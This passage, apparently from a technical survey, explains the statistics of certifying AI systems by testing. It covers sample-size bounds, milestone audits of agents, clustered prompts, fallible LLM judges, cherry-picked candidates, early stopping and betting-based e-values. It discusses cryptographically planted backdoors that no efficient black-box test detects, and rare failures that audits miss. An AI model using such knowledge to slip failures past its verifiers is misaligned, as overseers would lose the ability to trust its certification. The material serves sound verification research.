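For campaigns with a small chance of success, a record with no successes must contain at least about ln(1/α) × (B/ε)^(1/k) failures if the agent always starts again, and ln(1/α) × B/(k!ε)^(1/k) if it keeps its progress. Here B is the number of attempts in the campaign, k is the number of milestones, α is the error allowance, and ε is the largest acceptable probability that the campaign succeeds. For a million attempts with four milestones, α = 2.5% and ε = 0.01%, the best certificates need the following numbers of failures.

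| What a failed attempt costs the agent | Clean results needed for a million attempts | If B doubles, the number grows by about |
|---|---|---|
| All progress so far | 1,200 | 19% |
| Only the attempt itself | 16 million | 100% |

The milestones between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment, which the agent has to pass without a failure. The longest segments determine how many runs the audit needs. If the budget is large enough, the agent will almost certainly get through the shorter ones eventually, so testing them adds little. The most efficient audit spreads nearly all its runs equally over the milestones in the segments that are still hard to pass.

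These numbers are small because the bound multiplies the milestone probabilities. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would support only a limit of 8.8% on the success probability of one such attempt, while the forty milestone failures support 0.006%. Three assumptions make the multiplication valid:

1. The agent can't skip a milestone, find another route or keep progress that a failure should erase.
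2. Every attempt counts toward the budget.
3. Whatever has happened so far, the next attempt succeeds with probability at most the one that applied in the audit.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose that some hidden feature of the setup makes every attempt succeed in 5% of campaigns, and that every attempt fails in the rest. An audit that starts afresh each time would measure a 5% success rate at each milestone. For two milestones and two attempts, multiplying these rates gives 0.25%, but the agent finishes in 5% of campaigns. An agent that learns from its failures would also violate the assumption. The audit doesn't test it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone estimates understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

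### Failures that no efficient test finds

In all these cases a counterexample is rare because of chance or the structure of the problem, but someone can also hide one on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant failures that no efficient black-box test (one that only submits inputs and looks at the outputs) will find. Even a tester who can compare the classifier with the original can't feasibly compute an input on which the two differ, while the person who planted the failures can produce such inputs at will.

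For a verifier who uses bound A, this means p is too small for any realistic budget, however she designs her trials. Her tolerance is still correct, because the planted failures are rare under any distribution she can feasibly sample from, but it does not protect against the person who knows where they are. The theorem shows that such classifiers can exist but does not indicate how many do.

### The alignment-verification trilemma

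Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues for a much broader limit. An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it reliably pursues the goals its designers intended. Agarwal asks for a verification procedure with three properties. It should be sound, meaning that it never certifies a misaligned system. It should be general, meaning that it covers every possible input and certifies every aligned system. And it should be tractable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. The paper claims that no procedure can have all three, on these premises:

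1. Alignment depends on what a system computes, and some systems are aligned while others are not.
2. Two networks that give the same output on every input can still differ in alignment, because their internal workings differ.
3. The certificate must hold for all inputs, of which there are infinitely many.
4. The verifier can examine only finitely many inputs.
5. No finite set of inputs settles whether a system is aligned.
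6. The systems under consideration are flexible enough that someone could change their behavior on some inputs and leave the rest alone.

Agarwal argues from the first and third premises that a sound and general procedure can't be tractable. Deciding whether a property holds for every input is NP-hard even for simple networks and simple properties, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. No algorithm can decide this for models that can carry out any computation when given unlimited memory or reasoning steps.

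The second premise supports an argument that a sound and tractable procedure can't be general. A verifier must give the same verdict on two networks that compute the same thing, so if only one of them is aligned, the verdict is wrong for one of them. This argument is weak because the second premise contradicts the first. Alignment can't depend only on what a system computes and also differ between two systems that compute the same thing. Most of the evidence Agarwal cites for the second premise concerns systems that agree on their training data but behave differently elsewhere, which is impossible for networks that agree on every input.

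A black-box test can't distinguish two systems that agree on every input it examines and differ on others, as in the classifier example when all the draws miss. The remaining premises support an argument that, for this reason, a general and tractable procedure can't be sound. But a verifier may also read the network's weights, and the tools that Hadad and colleagues use prove facts about infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

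The argument from computational hardness is enough on its own for the conclusion, because saying that any two of the properties exclude the third just means that all three can't hold together. But that argument concerns the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts the result and adds that particular systems and properties may still be easy to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the claim to finite systems, but it also says that only some specifications are hard.

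Agarwal stresses that giving up any one of the properties makes verification possible again. A verifier who gives up tractability can use exact solvers on networks of moderate size. If she gives up full generality, she can prove a property over a bounded set of inputs or run the classifier on all 10,000 listed rewordings. If she gives up strict soundness, she can test random inputs and bound the failure rate under the distribution she drew from. Agarwal calls this last option assurance and reserves the word "certificate" for guarantees without exceptions, so a sampled certificate would not qualify.

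A sampled certificate is not strictly sound, since it allows an error probability δ and ignores failures rarer than ε. Most computer scientists believe that randomized algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, even with a small chance of error, so allowing δ alone would not be enough for properties this hard. The tolerance ε makes checking them feasible, but it leaves out rare failures that a planner or an attacker may seek out.

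## Dependent trials, imperfect checks and claims about rates

The formula (1 − p)^K depends on the trials being independent and on the verifier recognizing every counterexample she draws. Without independence, the probability that all K trials miss is still a product,

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K),

where p₁ is the chance that the first trial exposes the counterexample, p₂ is the chance that the next one does if the first missed, and so on. If none of these chances is below p, the product is at most (1 − p)^K and all the earlier bounds hold. Dependence does harm only when a miss makes further misses more likely.

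### Draws without replacement

A verifier who never tests the same rewording twice makes dependent draws, but the dependence helps her. Suppose F of the N rewordings fail. After i misses, all F are still among the N − i that remain, so the next draw finds one with probability F/(N − i), which grows with every miss. The probability that K draws all miss is

[(N − F)/N] × [(N − F − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − F − K + 1)/(N − K + 1)].

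This is the zero-failure case of the hypergeometric distribution. The first factor is 1 − F/N and the others are smaller, so the product is at most (1 − F/N)^K.

With 500 failures among 10,000 rewordings, the probability that 59 draws miss every failure is 4.81% without replacement and 4.85% with replacement. Even without replacement, 58 draws are too few to bring it below 5%. The difference matters when the sample is a large part of the list. If five of 100 rewordings fail, getting below 5% takes 45 draws without replacement, compared with 59 with replacement. In a worked example from *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, an auditor draws 300 of 70,000 items that a filter excluded and finds nothing relevant among them. At an error allowance of 2.5%, the upper bound on the number of wrongly excluded items is 856 using the formula for independent draws and 853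 using the exact formula.

The same paper proves that choosing each case in light of the earlier results can't save much. Consider a verifier who wants to certify that fewer than m of N cases fail. She may do so wrongly with probability at most δ, and when there are no failures she must succeed with probability at least 1 − β. Then, on a list without failures, she has to test at least

(1 − β − δ) N/m

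cases on average. On such a list every result is the same, so she learns nothing that could guide her next choice. If someone now hides m failures at random places, the T cases she would have tested include one of them with probability at most mT/N. Otherwise she sees exactly what she would have seen on the clean list and certifies it. With β = δ = 5%, ruling out even a single failure among 10,000 takes at least 9,000 tests on average, and plain random draws without replacement take 9,500.

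### Many versions of one prompt

Suppose the 10,000 rewordings come from 1,000 templates with ten versions each, and 50 of the templates fail in all ten versions, so there are again 500 failures. A verifier who draws every rewording separately from the full list doesn't need to know about the templates, because her draws are independent and p is 0.05. If she instead draws six templates and runs all ten versions of each, the versions of a template either all pass or all fail, so her 60 evaluations count as only six trials. The probability that all six miss the failures is 0.95^6, or 74%, compared with 4.6% for 60 separate draws.

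The independent unit is whatever the tester drew at random, which in tests of language models is usually the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer generated from them as one cluster, since they share the prompt's topic, difficulty and effect on the model. In one of the paper's measurements, this reduces 195 rows to 75 units. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an evaluation set of 17,942 rows built from nine distinct sentences. If a model passed every row, treating the rows as independent would support a tolerance of 0.017% at δ = 5%, while treating only the nine sentences as independent would support a tolerance of 28%.

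Most clusters are less uniform than these templates. Statisticians describe them by the correlation ρ between results in the same cluster, which is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they always agree. With m results per cluster, the variance of the overall failure rate is larger than for independent results by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

called the design effect. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt. The correlation was only 0.171, yet the design effect was 5.15, so the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The study had first treated all 8,830 as independent, which made its confidence intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings survived a reanalysis by prompt.

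For exact intervals, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) advises against dividing the number of tests by the design effect and putting the result into the formula for a clean run, because the design effect corrects a variance and not the probability of seeing no failures. The table gives the probability of a clean run under different assumptions for 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, with a failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1.

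| Assumption | Probability of no failures in 520 prompts |
|---|---|
| All prompts independent | 0.5% |
| 520 divided by the design effect of 1.9, then treated as independent | 6.4% |
| Each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution | 2.6% |
| Most families never fail, and the rest fail on about 11% of prompts | 3.4% |

The last two rows have the same correlation but different answers, so knowing ρ isn't enough. Kaur recommends modeling the dependence, for example with the beta distribution in the third row, but then the certificate relies on that model being right.

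Drawing one variant per cluster avoids the problem. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* uses this design to stress-test a filter. An auditor tests one random variant of each of 300 independently drawn relevant items. Each test is an independent trial that fails with probability equal to the average share of failing variants, however similar the variants in a cluster are. If all 300 results are clean, the auditor can therefore conclude that this share is at most 1.22%, at an error allowance of 0.025.

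She can also test every variant and count a cluster as failed if any of them fails. She still has 300 trials, but if no cluster fails, she can make a stronger claim, that at most 1.22% of items have even one failing variant in their clusters.

Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's language model. The card reports that four of 328 harmful prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, but users receive responses, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Kaur also argues that when human experts attack a model by adapting each attempt to the last, a hundred attempts are one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random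 seed and no shared information.

### Judges that miss failures

A verifier who draws a failing case may not notice. For a text classifier she only has to compare two labels, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, and testers often leave it to another language model. Suppose the judge recognizes a drawn failure with probability q, with errors that are independent from trial to trial. A trial then exposes the claim with probability pq, and all K trials miss with probability at most

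(1 − pq)^K.

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.8, the verifier needs 74 trials instead of 59 for one claim at δ = 5%, and 283 instead of 225 for the thousand classifiers at δ = 1%. For a claim about a rate, she divides the tolerance by q, so at q = 0.8 a tolerance of 1.22% becomes 1.53%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* proves this rule for a judge who recognizes each failure with at least a known probability.

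The number q has to hold for the claim at hand, not only on average. A judge that catches 80% of all failures might catch four-fifths of every faulty classifier's failures. It might instead catch everything in four out of five faulty classifiers and nothing in the fifth, because that one fails in a way the judge doesn't recognize. In the first case, 74 trials miss with probability 4.9%. In the second, they miss with probability 22%, and no number of further trials brings this below 20%. More generally, if the judge is blind to the type of failure present with probability β, and otherwise recognizes a drawn failure with probability q, the chance of a miss is

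β + (1 − β)(1 − pq)^K,

which never falls below β. If β is 2%, a certificate with δ = 1% is impossible. The floor also changes the meaning of the certificate, since β describes which faults exist and which ones the judge can see. The verifier can't learn it from her own random draws.

Adding judges lowers β only if the judges make different errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) ran nine language models as judges on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so by the design-effect formula, the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent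 ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges they evaluated, even between models from different companies.

The 5.1% is good evidence that a panel of language models can all miss the same errors, and that a verifier who multiplies their error rates together will be far too confident. It is not an estimate of β, because it includes items on which the judges may have raised a false alarm, and perhaps some on which the reference answer was wrong.

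The only error that false alarms can cause is making a true claim fail. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, a flawless model gets through 300 trials without a flag only 4.9% of the time. A person can recheck the three or so flagged answers by hand. With many more flags, rechecking takes a lot of work, and the verifier may prefer to correct for false alarms statistically.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out such a correction. If the judge flags a real failure with probability q and a good answer with probability f, a model with true failure rate r has a share f + (q − f)r of its answers flagged. A limit of ε on the true rate therefore becomes a limit of

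f + (q − f)ε

on the flagged rate. For q = 0.9, f = 0.1 and ε = 5%, that is 14%. The verifier estimates q and f from a small set of answers that people have also labeled, and lowers the limit to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates and in the flagged rate.

That allowance can be very large. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 answers and the error allowance is 5%. If the verifier knew q and f exactly, she would certify any model with a flagged rate below 13.4%. If she estimated them from 100 failures and 100 good answers labeled by people, the same formula would lower the limit to 9.3%. Even a flawless model would then usually fail, because the judge flags about 10% of its answers. With 1,000 of each, the limit would be 12.4%. Labeling more answers with the judge would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-labeled set. Feng and colleagues call the loss from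 not knowing the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap", and they show that a test using the judge's labels is better than one using only the human-labeled answers if the judge is accurate enough.

### Claims that allow some failures

One failure doesn't refute the claim that a classifier changes its label on fewer than 10% of rewordings. The verifier has to decide beforehand how many failures she will accept. If the true failure rate is ε, the probability of at most k failures in n independent trials is the sum of

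C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n − i)

over i from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. For k = 0 this is the familiar (1 − ε)^n. The sum gets smaller as the failure rate rises, so if it is at most δ at a rate of ε, every classifier with a higher rate is even less likely to pass. For ε = δ = 0.10, the smallest plans are these:

| Failures accepted | Trials needed | Chance that a classifier failing 10% of the time passes | Chance that one failing 2% of the time passes |
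|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 9.8% | 64% |
| 1 | 38 | 9.5% | 82% |
| 2 | 52 | 9.7% | 91% |

All three plans protect the verifier equally well against a bad classifier. The extra trials in the larger plans help the developer of a good classifier, which would fail the 22-trial plan more than a third of the time.

The same sum also turns an observed number of failures into an upper bound on the failure rate. After seeing k failures in n trials, the verifier finds the rate u at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ. This u is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. It falls below the true rate r only if the observed count is so low that, at rate r, a count that low or lower has probability less than δ, so the bound is too low with probability less than δ. For k = 0, u is the familiar tolerance 1 − δ^(1/n).

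A few failures weaken the bound considerably. In the example with 300 draws from 70,000 excluded items, finding one relevant item in the sample raises the limit from 853 to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

Hoeffding's inequality is easier to use and covers more cases. For n independent values between 0 and 1, it bounds the probability that their average falls short of its expected value by t or more:

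e^(−2nt²).

Setting this equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which the verifier adds to the observed average to get an upper bound. Each value can be a yes-or-no result or a fraction, such as the share of a prompt's versions that fail. Hoeffding's bound is much looser than the exact one when failures are rare. For 300 clean clusters and δ = 0.025, it is 7.84%, compared with the exact 1.22%, and reaching 1.22% would take about 12,350 clean clusters. With ε = δ = 0.10 and no failures, Hoeffding's bound requires 116 trials, while the exact bound requires 22.

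Hoeffding's bound is so much weaker because it allows for the most variable case, a rate near one half, even when the observed rate is near zero. If the true rate were ε, a clean run of n trials would have probability about e^(−εn), so n only has to grow in proportion to 1/ε. Estimating an unknown rate is harder because the typical random error of an observed share is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the true rate. For r near one half, this is about 1/(2√n), so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many trials.

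| ε | Clean trials to show that a rate is below ε (δ = 5%) | Trials to estimate any rate to within ε, by Hoeffding's bound (δ = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 185 |
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |

The last column somewhat overstates the number of trials needed. By the usual normal approximation, estimating a rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 trials if the rate is near 50%, and about 750 if it is near 2%. But the number does grow as 1/ε² for rates that are not close to 0 or 1.

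Comparing two models' harm rates can take many more prompts than bounding one model's rate. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at δ = 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% rate, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

### Claims that no counterexample refutes

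The claim that a model is nearly the best in its class is harder to check than a claim about a single model's failure rate. An input on which the model errs cannot refute it, because the best model may err there too. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that an error rate of 15% could be excellent or very poor, depending on the rest of the class. The verifier can estimate the model's own error to within ε from a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², but she would also need to know the error of the best alternative.

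If the class is a short list, she can test every classifier on it. For the 1,000 classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that 9,765 shared draws are enough to estimate every failure rate to within 2.5 percentage points, with at most a 1% chance that any estimate is off by more. The classifier with the lowest measured rate then has a true failure rate within five points of the best. This is over 40 times the 225 draws that bound B required, although the number of draws still grows only logarithmically with the number of classifiers.

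For larger classes, Goldwasser and colleagues let the developer help the verifier, in a framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. Each draws labeled examples from the same unknown distribution, and they exchange messages before the verifier either accepts a model or rejects. If the developer is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, accept a model whose error is within ε of the best in the class. If the developer is dishonest, the verifier may accept a worse model with probability at most δ, no matter how much computing power the developer has. Here ε is the permitted gap to the best model's error, not a failure rate.

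If the verifier knows that some model in the class makes no errors, the task is easy. She only has to check that the proposed model's own error is small, and the number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the class. Without that knowledge, the developer can't spare her all the work. Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that for δ = 1/3 and any class of VC dimension d, she needs at least

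(C√d − c)/ε²

labeled examples, where C and c are positive constants. This holds even if the honest developer knows the whole distribution.

The proof starts with d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which exist by the definition of VC dimension. In one scenario, the true labels are fair coin flips, so every model is wrong half the time. In the other, each input has a hidden preferred label that comes up with probability 1/2 + ε, so the best model errs with probability 1/2 − ε. A dishonest developer could present a useless model and claim that the labels are pure noise, so the verifier must distinguish the two scenarios.

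She can't do this from inputs she has seen only once, because a single label looks like a fair coin flip in both scenarios if she doesn't know which label is more likely for that input. She needs inputs that appear at least twice. Two labels for the same input agree with probability 1/2 under pure noise and 1/2 + 2ε² otherwise, so she needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs of examples with the same input to detect the difference. A sample of s examples contains about s²/(2d) such pairs, so s must be on the order of √d/ε². This is a rough count, but Mutreja and Shafer derive the bound rigorously from an earlier result on telling these two kinds of distribution apart.

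Learning a nearly best model from scratch takes a number of samples proportional to d, so verification can reduce the dependence on d to its square root at best. It does so for some classes, such as models that answer yes on up to d intervals of a line and no everywhere else. The developer divides the line into about d/ε equally likely pieces and sends the verifier a summary of the distribution over those pieces and their labels, which she checks against her own samples. Checking a proposed distribution takes roughly the square root of the number of pieces in samples, far fewer than estimating it. If the summary passes, she can use it to find a nearly best model. Her sample grows with √d, while the honest developer's grows with d².

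Verification does not save samples for every class. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which the verifier needs as many samples as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor, at least if the model she accepts must belong to the class.

Mutreja and Shafer also propose a weaker claim, that a model is nearly as good as the expected result of a particular training algorithm. Developers often can't prove that their algorithm finds a nearly best model, and a customer may only want to know that her model is about as good as one the algorithm would have produced from good data. For some algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages, verifying this claim takes fewer samples than running the algorithm.

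## Choosing candidates after seeing results, and stopping early

If all 1,000 classifiers are false, with 500 failing rewordings each, about 48 of them still pass 59 draws. Suppose the developer picks one of these and asks for a certificate with δ = 5%, because 59 clean draws were enough for a single classifier. The verifier should refuse, because Bound A covers a classifier chosen before the draws, and the developer picked this one only because it passed. If each classifier had its own draws, at least one of the 1,000 would be practically certain to pass, so a developer who shows only the best result can almost always obtain a false certificate.

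### Allowing for the choice

Bound B solves the problem by covering every classifier the developer could have picked. At δ = 5% it requires 194 draws. The verifier can then certify all the classifiers that pass, and the developer may choose among them for any reason.

The verifier can also use the first 59 draws only to choose a classifier, and then test it on 59 fresh ones. Bound A applies because she makes the choice before the draws that count. This takes far fewer evaluations, but it covers only the chosen classifier. If that one fails and the developer offers another from the 48, testing it gives her another chance to make a mistake. If she gave all 48 a fresh test, she would expect two or three false ones to pass again. If she is willing to test up to five, she should allow a 1% chance of error for each, which takes 90 fresh draws per classifier.

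The union bound allows unequal error shares, as long as they add up to δ and the verifier fixes them before the draws. If the developer has a favorite among the 1,000 candidates, the verifier can give it half of the 5% and divide the other half equally among the remaining 999. The favorite then needs 72 draws and each of the others needs 207, compared with 194 for every candidate under equal shares.

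| Method (δ = 5%) | Draws | Evaluations | What she can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 194 | 194,000 | Every classifier that passes |
| Fresh draws for one choice | 59 + 59 | 59,059 | The chosen classifier |
| Half of δ for a favorite | 72 for the favorite, 207 for the others | 206,865 | Every classifier that passes |

If she wants a single certificate for all 1,000 classifiers together, 59 shared draws are enough. If the joint claim is false, it is false for at least one classifier, and she can issue the certificate only if that classifier passes, which has probability at most 4.85%. He et al. prove this for the claim that every candidate on a list falls short of some threshold. But a single failure prevents her from issuing the certificate, and she can't then certify the other 999 classifiers from the same 59 draws.

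She can also avoid the factor M by ordering the classifiers before drawing and certifying them in that order until one fails. She can't issue a false certificate unless the first false classifier on the list passes, so 59 draws are again enough. Classifiers after the first failure get no certificate, however good they are.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this rule to power grids. Operators need to know which single-line outages would overload another line, but fully simulating every outage is too slow. The method therefore scores the outages with a fast formula and fully simulates a random sample to determine how high a score operators can safely ignore. It tests the possible cutoffs from the strictest upward and stops at the first that fails.

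Manoharan also looks at some of the simulated results before choosing whichever of eight sample sizes is predicted to need the least total work. To allow for that choice, the method tests at δ/8. In the classifier example, the same correction would raise the number of draws from 59 to 99.

### Tuning on the verifier's draws

Suppose the developer sees the 59 rewordings and adds an exception to his classifier for each one that fails. The new classifier is certain to pass on those 59, even if it fails on every other rewording. The formula (1 − p)^K requires the failing rewordings to be fixed before the draws, but here the draws determined which rewordings still fail.

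The old draws can still be used if a union bound covers every classifier that the tuning could have produced. The same argument lets a learner pick a rule after seeing the examples. If the developer may adjust only 20 settings with ten possible values each, there are 10^20 possible classifiers, and 957 draws are enough for all of them at δ = 5%. Alamo and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for controllers whose settings lie on a grid, and it holds for every design that passes, including one found by an imperfect search.

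If he may add exceptions for any rewordings, there are 2^10,000 possible classifiers. The bound then requires about 135,000 draws, many times the length of the list. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that revise how they learn. Their statistical guarantees hold only if the whole family of predictors they could reach stays limited in capacity.

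### Candidates proposed one after another

In practice, engineers often test a design, learn from its failures and propose another. They may not know how many designs they will try, so they can't divide δ equally. Alamo and colleagues give a general procedure for this, called sequential probabilistic validation:

1. The engineer proposes candidate number k, using anything she has learned so far.
2. She tests it on M(k) fresh random cases.
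3. She accepts it if at most m(k) of them fail. Otherwise she goes on to candidate k + 1.

Candidate k gets the error share δμ(k), where the numbers μ(k) add up to at most 1. One choice is μ(k) = 6/(π²k²), which adds up to exactly 1 over all k. If she accepts no failures, the sample size is

M(k) = ln(π²k²/(6δ)) / ε,

rounded up. For ε = δ = 5%, this gives the following schedule.

| Candidate | Error share | Fresh draws |
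|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 70 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 98 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 162 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 255 |
| 1,000 | 0.000003% | 347 |

Each candidate is fixed before its own draws, so if it fails on more than a share ε of cases, it passes with probability at most δμ(k). By the union bound, the probability that she ever accepts such a candidate is at most δ, however long she searches. Each candidate needs fresh draws because it may depend on all the earlier draws.

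If she had known that she would try at most 1,000 candidates, she could have used equal shares, with 199 draws for each candidate by the same simple formula. The schedule requires fewer draws than that for each of the first 24 candidates and more from the 26th on, but it needs no limit on the number of attempts.

A rule that allows no failures can reject every good design. In an example from Alamo and colleagues, δ is 0.01% and the best possible design fails in 7.4% of cases, within the 10% tolerance. The first test takes 98 draws, and even the best design passes it only about once in 1,900 tries. Later tests take more draws. By their calculation, a search through a million candidates has a more than 99% chance of accepting none.

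They therefore let the number of accepted failures grow with k. With L = ln(1/(δμ(k))), the sample size becomes

M(k) = (m(k) + L + √(2m(k)L)) / ε.

If m(k) = k in the same example, candidate 1,000 is tested on 12,405 draws and can fail up to 1,000 of them (8.1%) and still pass. The best design would pass this test more than 99% of the time. Alamo and colleagues prove that such a search eventually succeeds with probability 1 if its chance of proposing a design whose failure rate is safely below ε never falls below a fixed positive minimum.

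*SGM* (2025) applies shrinking error shares to AI systems that propose changes to themselves. Each change has to show an improvement within its share of a fixed total. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) does something similar and includes a correction for adopted changes that alter the conditions under which the system is judged. However, the paper states that the combination of methods is not proven safe.

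### Stopping when the results look good

A verifier can also go wrong with a single candidate if she lets the results decide when to stop. If the claim allows no counterexamples, she can safely stop at the first confirmed one. She still certifies only after 59 clean draws, so the probability of a false certificate stays at 4.85%. The check of a classifier with 500 failing rewordings then ends after 19 draws on average instead of 59. But she can't stop early to accept. If she certified after 30 clean draws, such a classifier would pass 21% of the time.

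For a claim about a rate, both kinds of early decision need care. The earlier plans for a 10% failure rate at δ = 10% accept no failures in 22 trials, one in 38 or two in 52. Suppose she starts with the first plan and continues to the next whenever there are too many failures. A classifier that fails exactly 10% of the time has a 9.8% chance of passing the first plan. Its chance of having passed rises to 14.3% by the end of the second plan and 17.3% by the end of the third. If she could continue forever with ever longer plans of this kind, she would be certain to accept it eventually.

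She could give each of the three plans a third of the 10%, but then she has to decide in advance how often she will look.

### Betting against a hypothesis

There is a way to look after every trial without setting a limit. The verifier plays a betting game against the hypothesis she hopes to refute, here that the classifier fails on at least 10% of rewordings. She starts with $1. Whenever a rewording passes, she multiplies her money by 0.98/0.9, or about 1.089. Whenever one fails, she multiplies it by 0.02/0.1, so she keeps a fifth. If the true failure rate is 10%, the expected factor is

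0.9 × 0.98/0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02/0.1 = 1,

and the game is fair. If the rate is higher, she loses money on average. She certifies the classifier when she has $10, which is 1/δ.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) gives the formal definitions. An e-value is a nonnegative random quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a sequence of nonnegative quantities whose expected value is still at most 1 whenever she stops, as long as she bases the decision to stop only on the results so far. Her money is an e-process because no stopping rule can turn a fair or losing game into a winning one.

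If the hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality. To derive it for δ = 1/10, suppose a bettor starts with $1, bets against the hypothesis, and stops when she has $10 or after n trials, whichever comes first. If the hypothesis is true, her expected money when she stops is at most $1. If she reaches $10 with probability x, her expected money is at least $10 times x, so x is at most 1/10. This holds for every n, so it also holds when the number of trials is unlimited. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once. *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes it as a limit on the cumulative error over all looks.

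| Failures so far | Trials needed with a plan fixed in advance | Trials needed with the betting game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 28 |
| 1 | 38 | 47 |
| 2 | 52 | 67 |

With a fixed plan she has to choose one row beforehand, but in the betting game she can use whichever row she reaches first and continue past the end of the table if necessary. A classifier that fails 2% of the time, which the 22-trial plan would often reject, eventually passes the betting game with probability 1, after about 46 trials on average. The factors 0.98/0.9 and 0.02/0.1 come from a guess that the true failure rate is 2%. A bad guess makes the game slower but doesn't affect the error guarantee.

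For a claim that allows no counterexamples, the verifier can bet all her money on each trial. With p = 0.05, a pass multiplies her money by 1/0.95 and a failure leaves her with nothing. She has $19.59 after 58 passes and $20.62 after 59, so she reaches the $20 required for δ = 5% at the 59th, as in bound A. She then has either $20.62 or nothing, so the true error is 1/20.62 = 4.85% rather than 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyzes such gaps between the true error and δ for tests that end at a fixed limit.

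Zhang and colleagues use this version for people who question a language model about its answer in rounds that can differ in strength. If a false claim passes a round with probability at most q, even after allowing for human error, a pass multiplies the evidence by 1/q. One pass in a round that catches a false claim with probability p = 0.5 therefore counts for as much as 13 or 14 passes at p = 0.05. The person accepts the claim when the product of these factors reaches 1/δ, and the guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

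### Candidates that nobody can list

He and colleagues combine betting with unequal shares to study how language models work internally. They want to certify that a small set of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, is enough to carry the answer to a task. To test a set, they take two prompts with different right answers, copy the outputs of those heads from a run on one prompt into a run on the other, and check whether the model switches its answer. The claim to be certified is that some set of at most k heads succeeds in more than, say, 90% of cases.

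Picking the best-looking candidate set and reporting its score is unreliable. He and colleagues calculated the exact success rate of every candidate set for six models the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They then considered claims that were false by half a percentage point. They ran all the candidates on the same prompts and asserted the claim if any candidate cleared the threshold. This led them to assert a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

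Larger models can have up to 10^26 sets, so a union bound over all of them would add about 60 to ln(1/δ). He and colleagues avoid this by letting any search procedure propose sets one at a time. In the betting game, the verifier reserves a share 1/(j(j + 1)) of her dollar for the jth proposal and bets it only on trials run after that proposal. These shares never add up to more than $1, and she issues the certificate when her total reaches 1/δ dollars. The search may use any earlier results, because they can't influence later trials. The sixth proposal gets a share of 1/42, which adds only 3.7 to ln(1/δ). This added term depends on how early the search proposes a good set, not on the number of possible sets.

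They tried this on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the first live trial, they registered each claim with up to six candidate sets and a prediction of how many trials it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 live trials for each. The number of trials fell within their 80% prediction range for 89% of the claims. Giving every possible set an equal share would have taken 3.4 times as many trials in the median case, and more than ten times as many for 16 claims.

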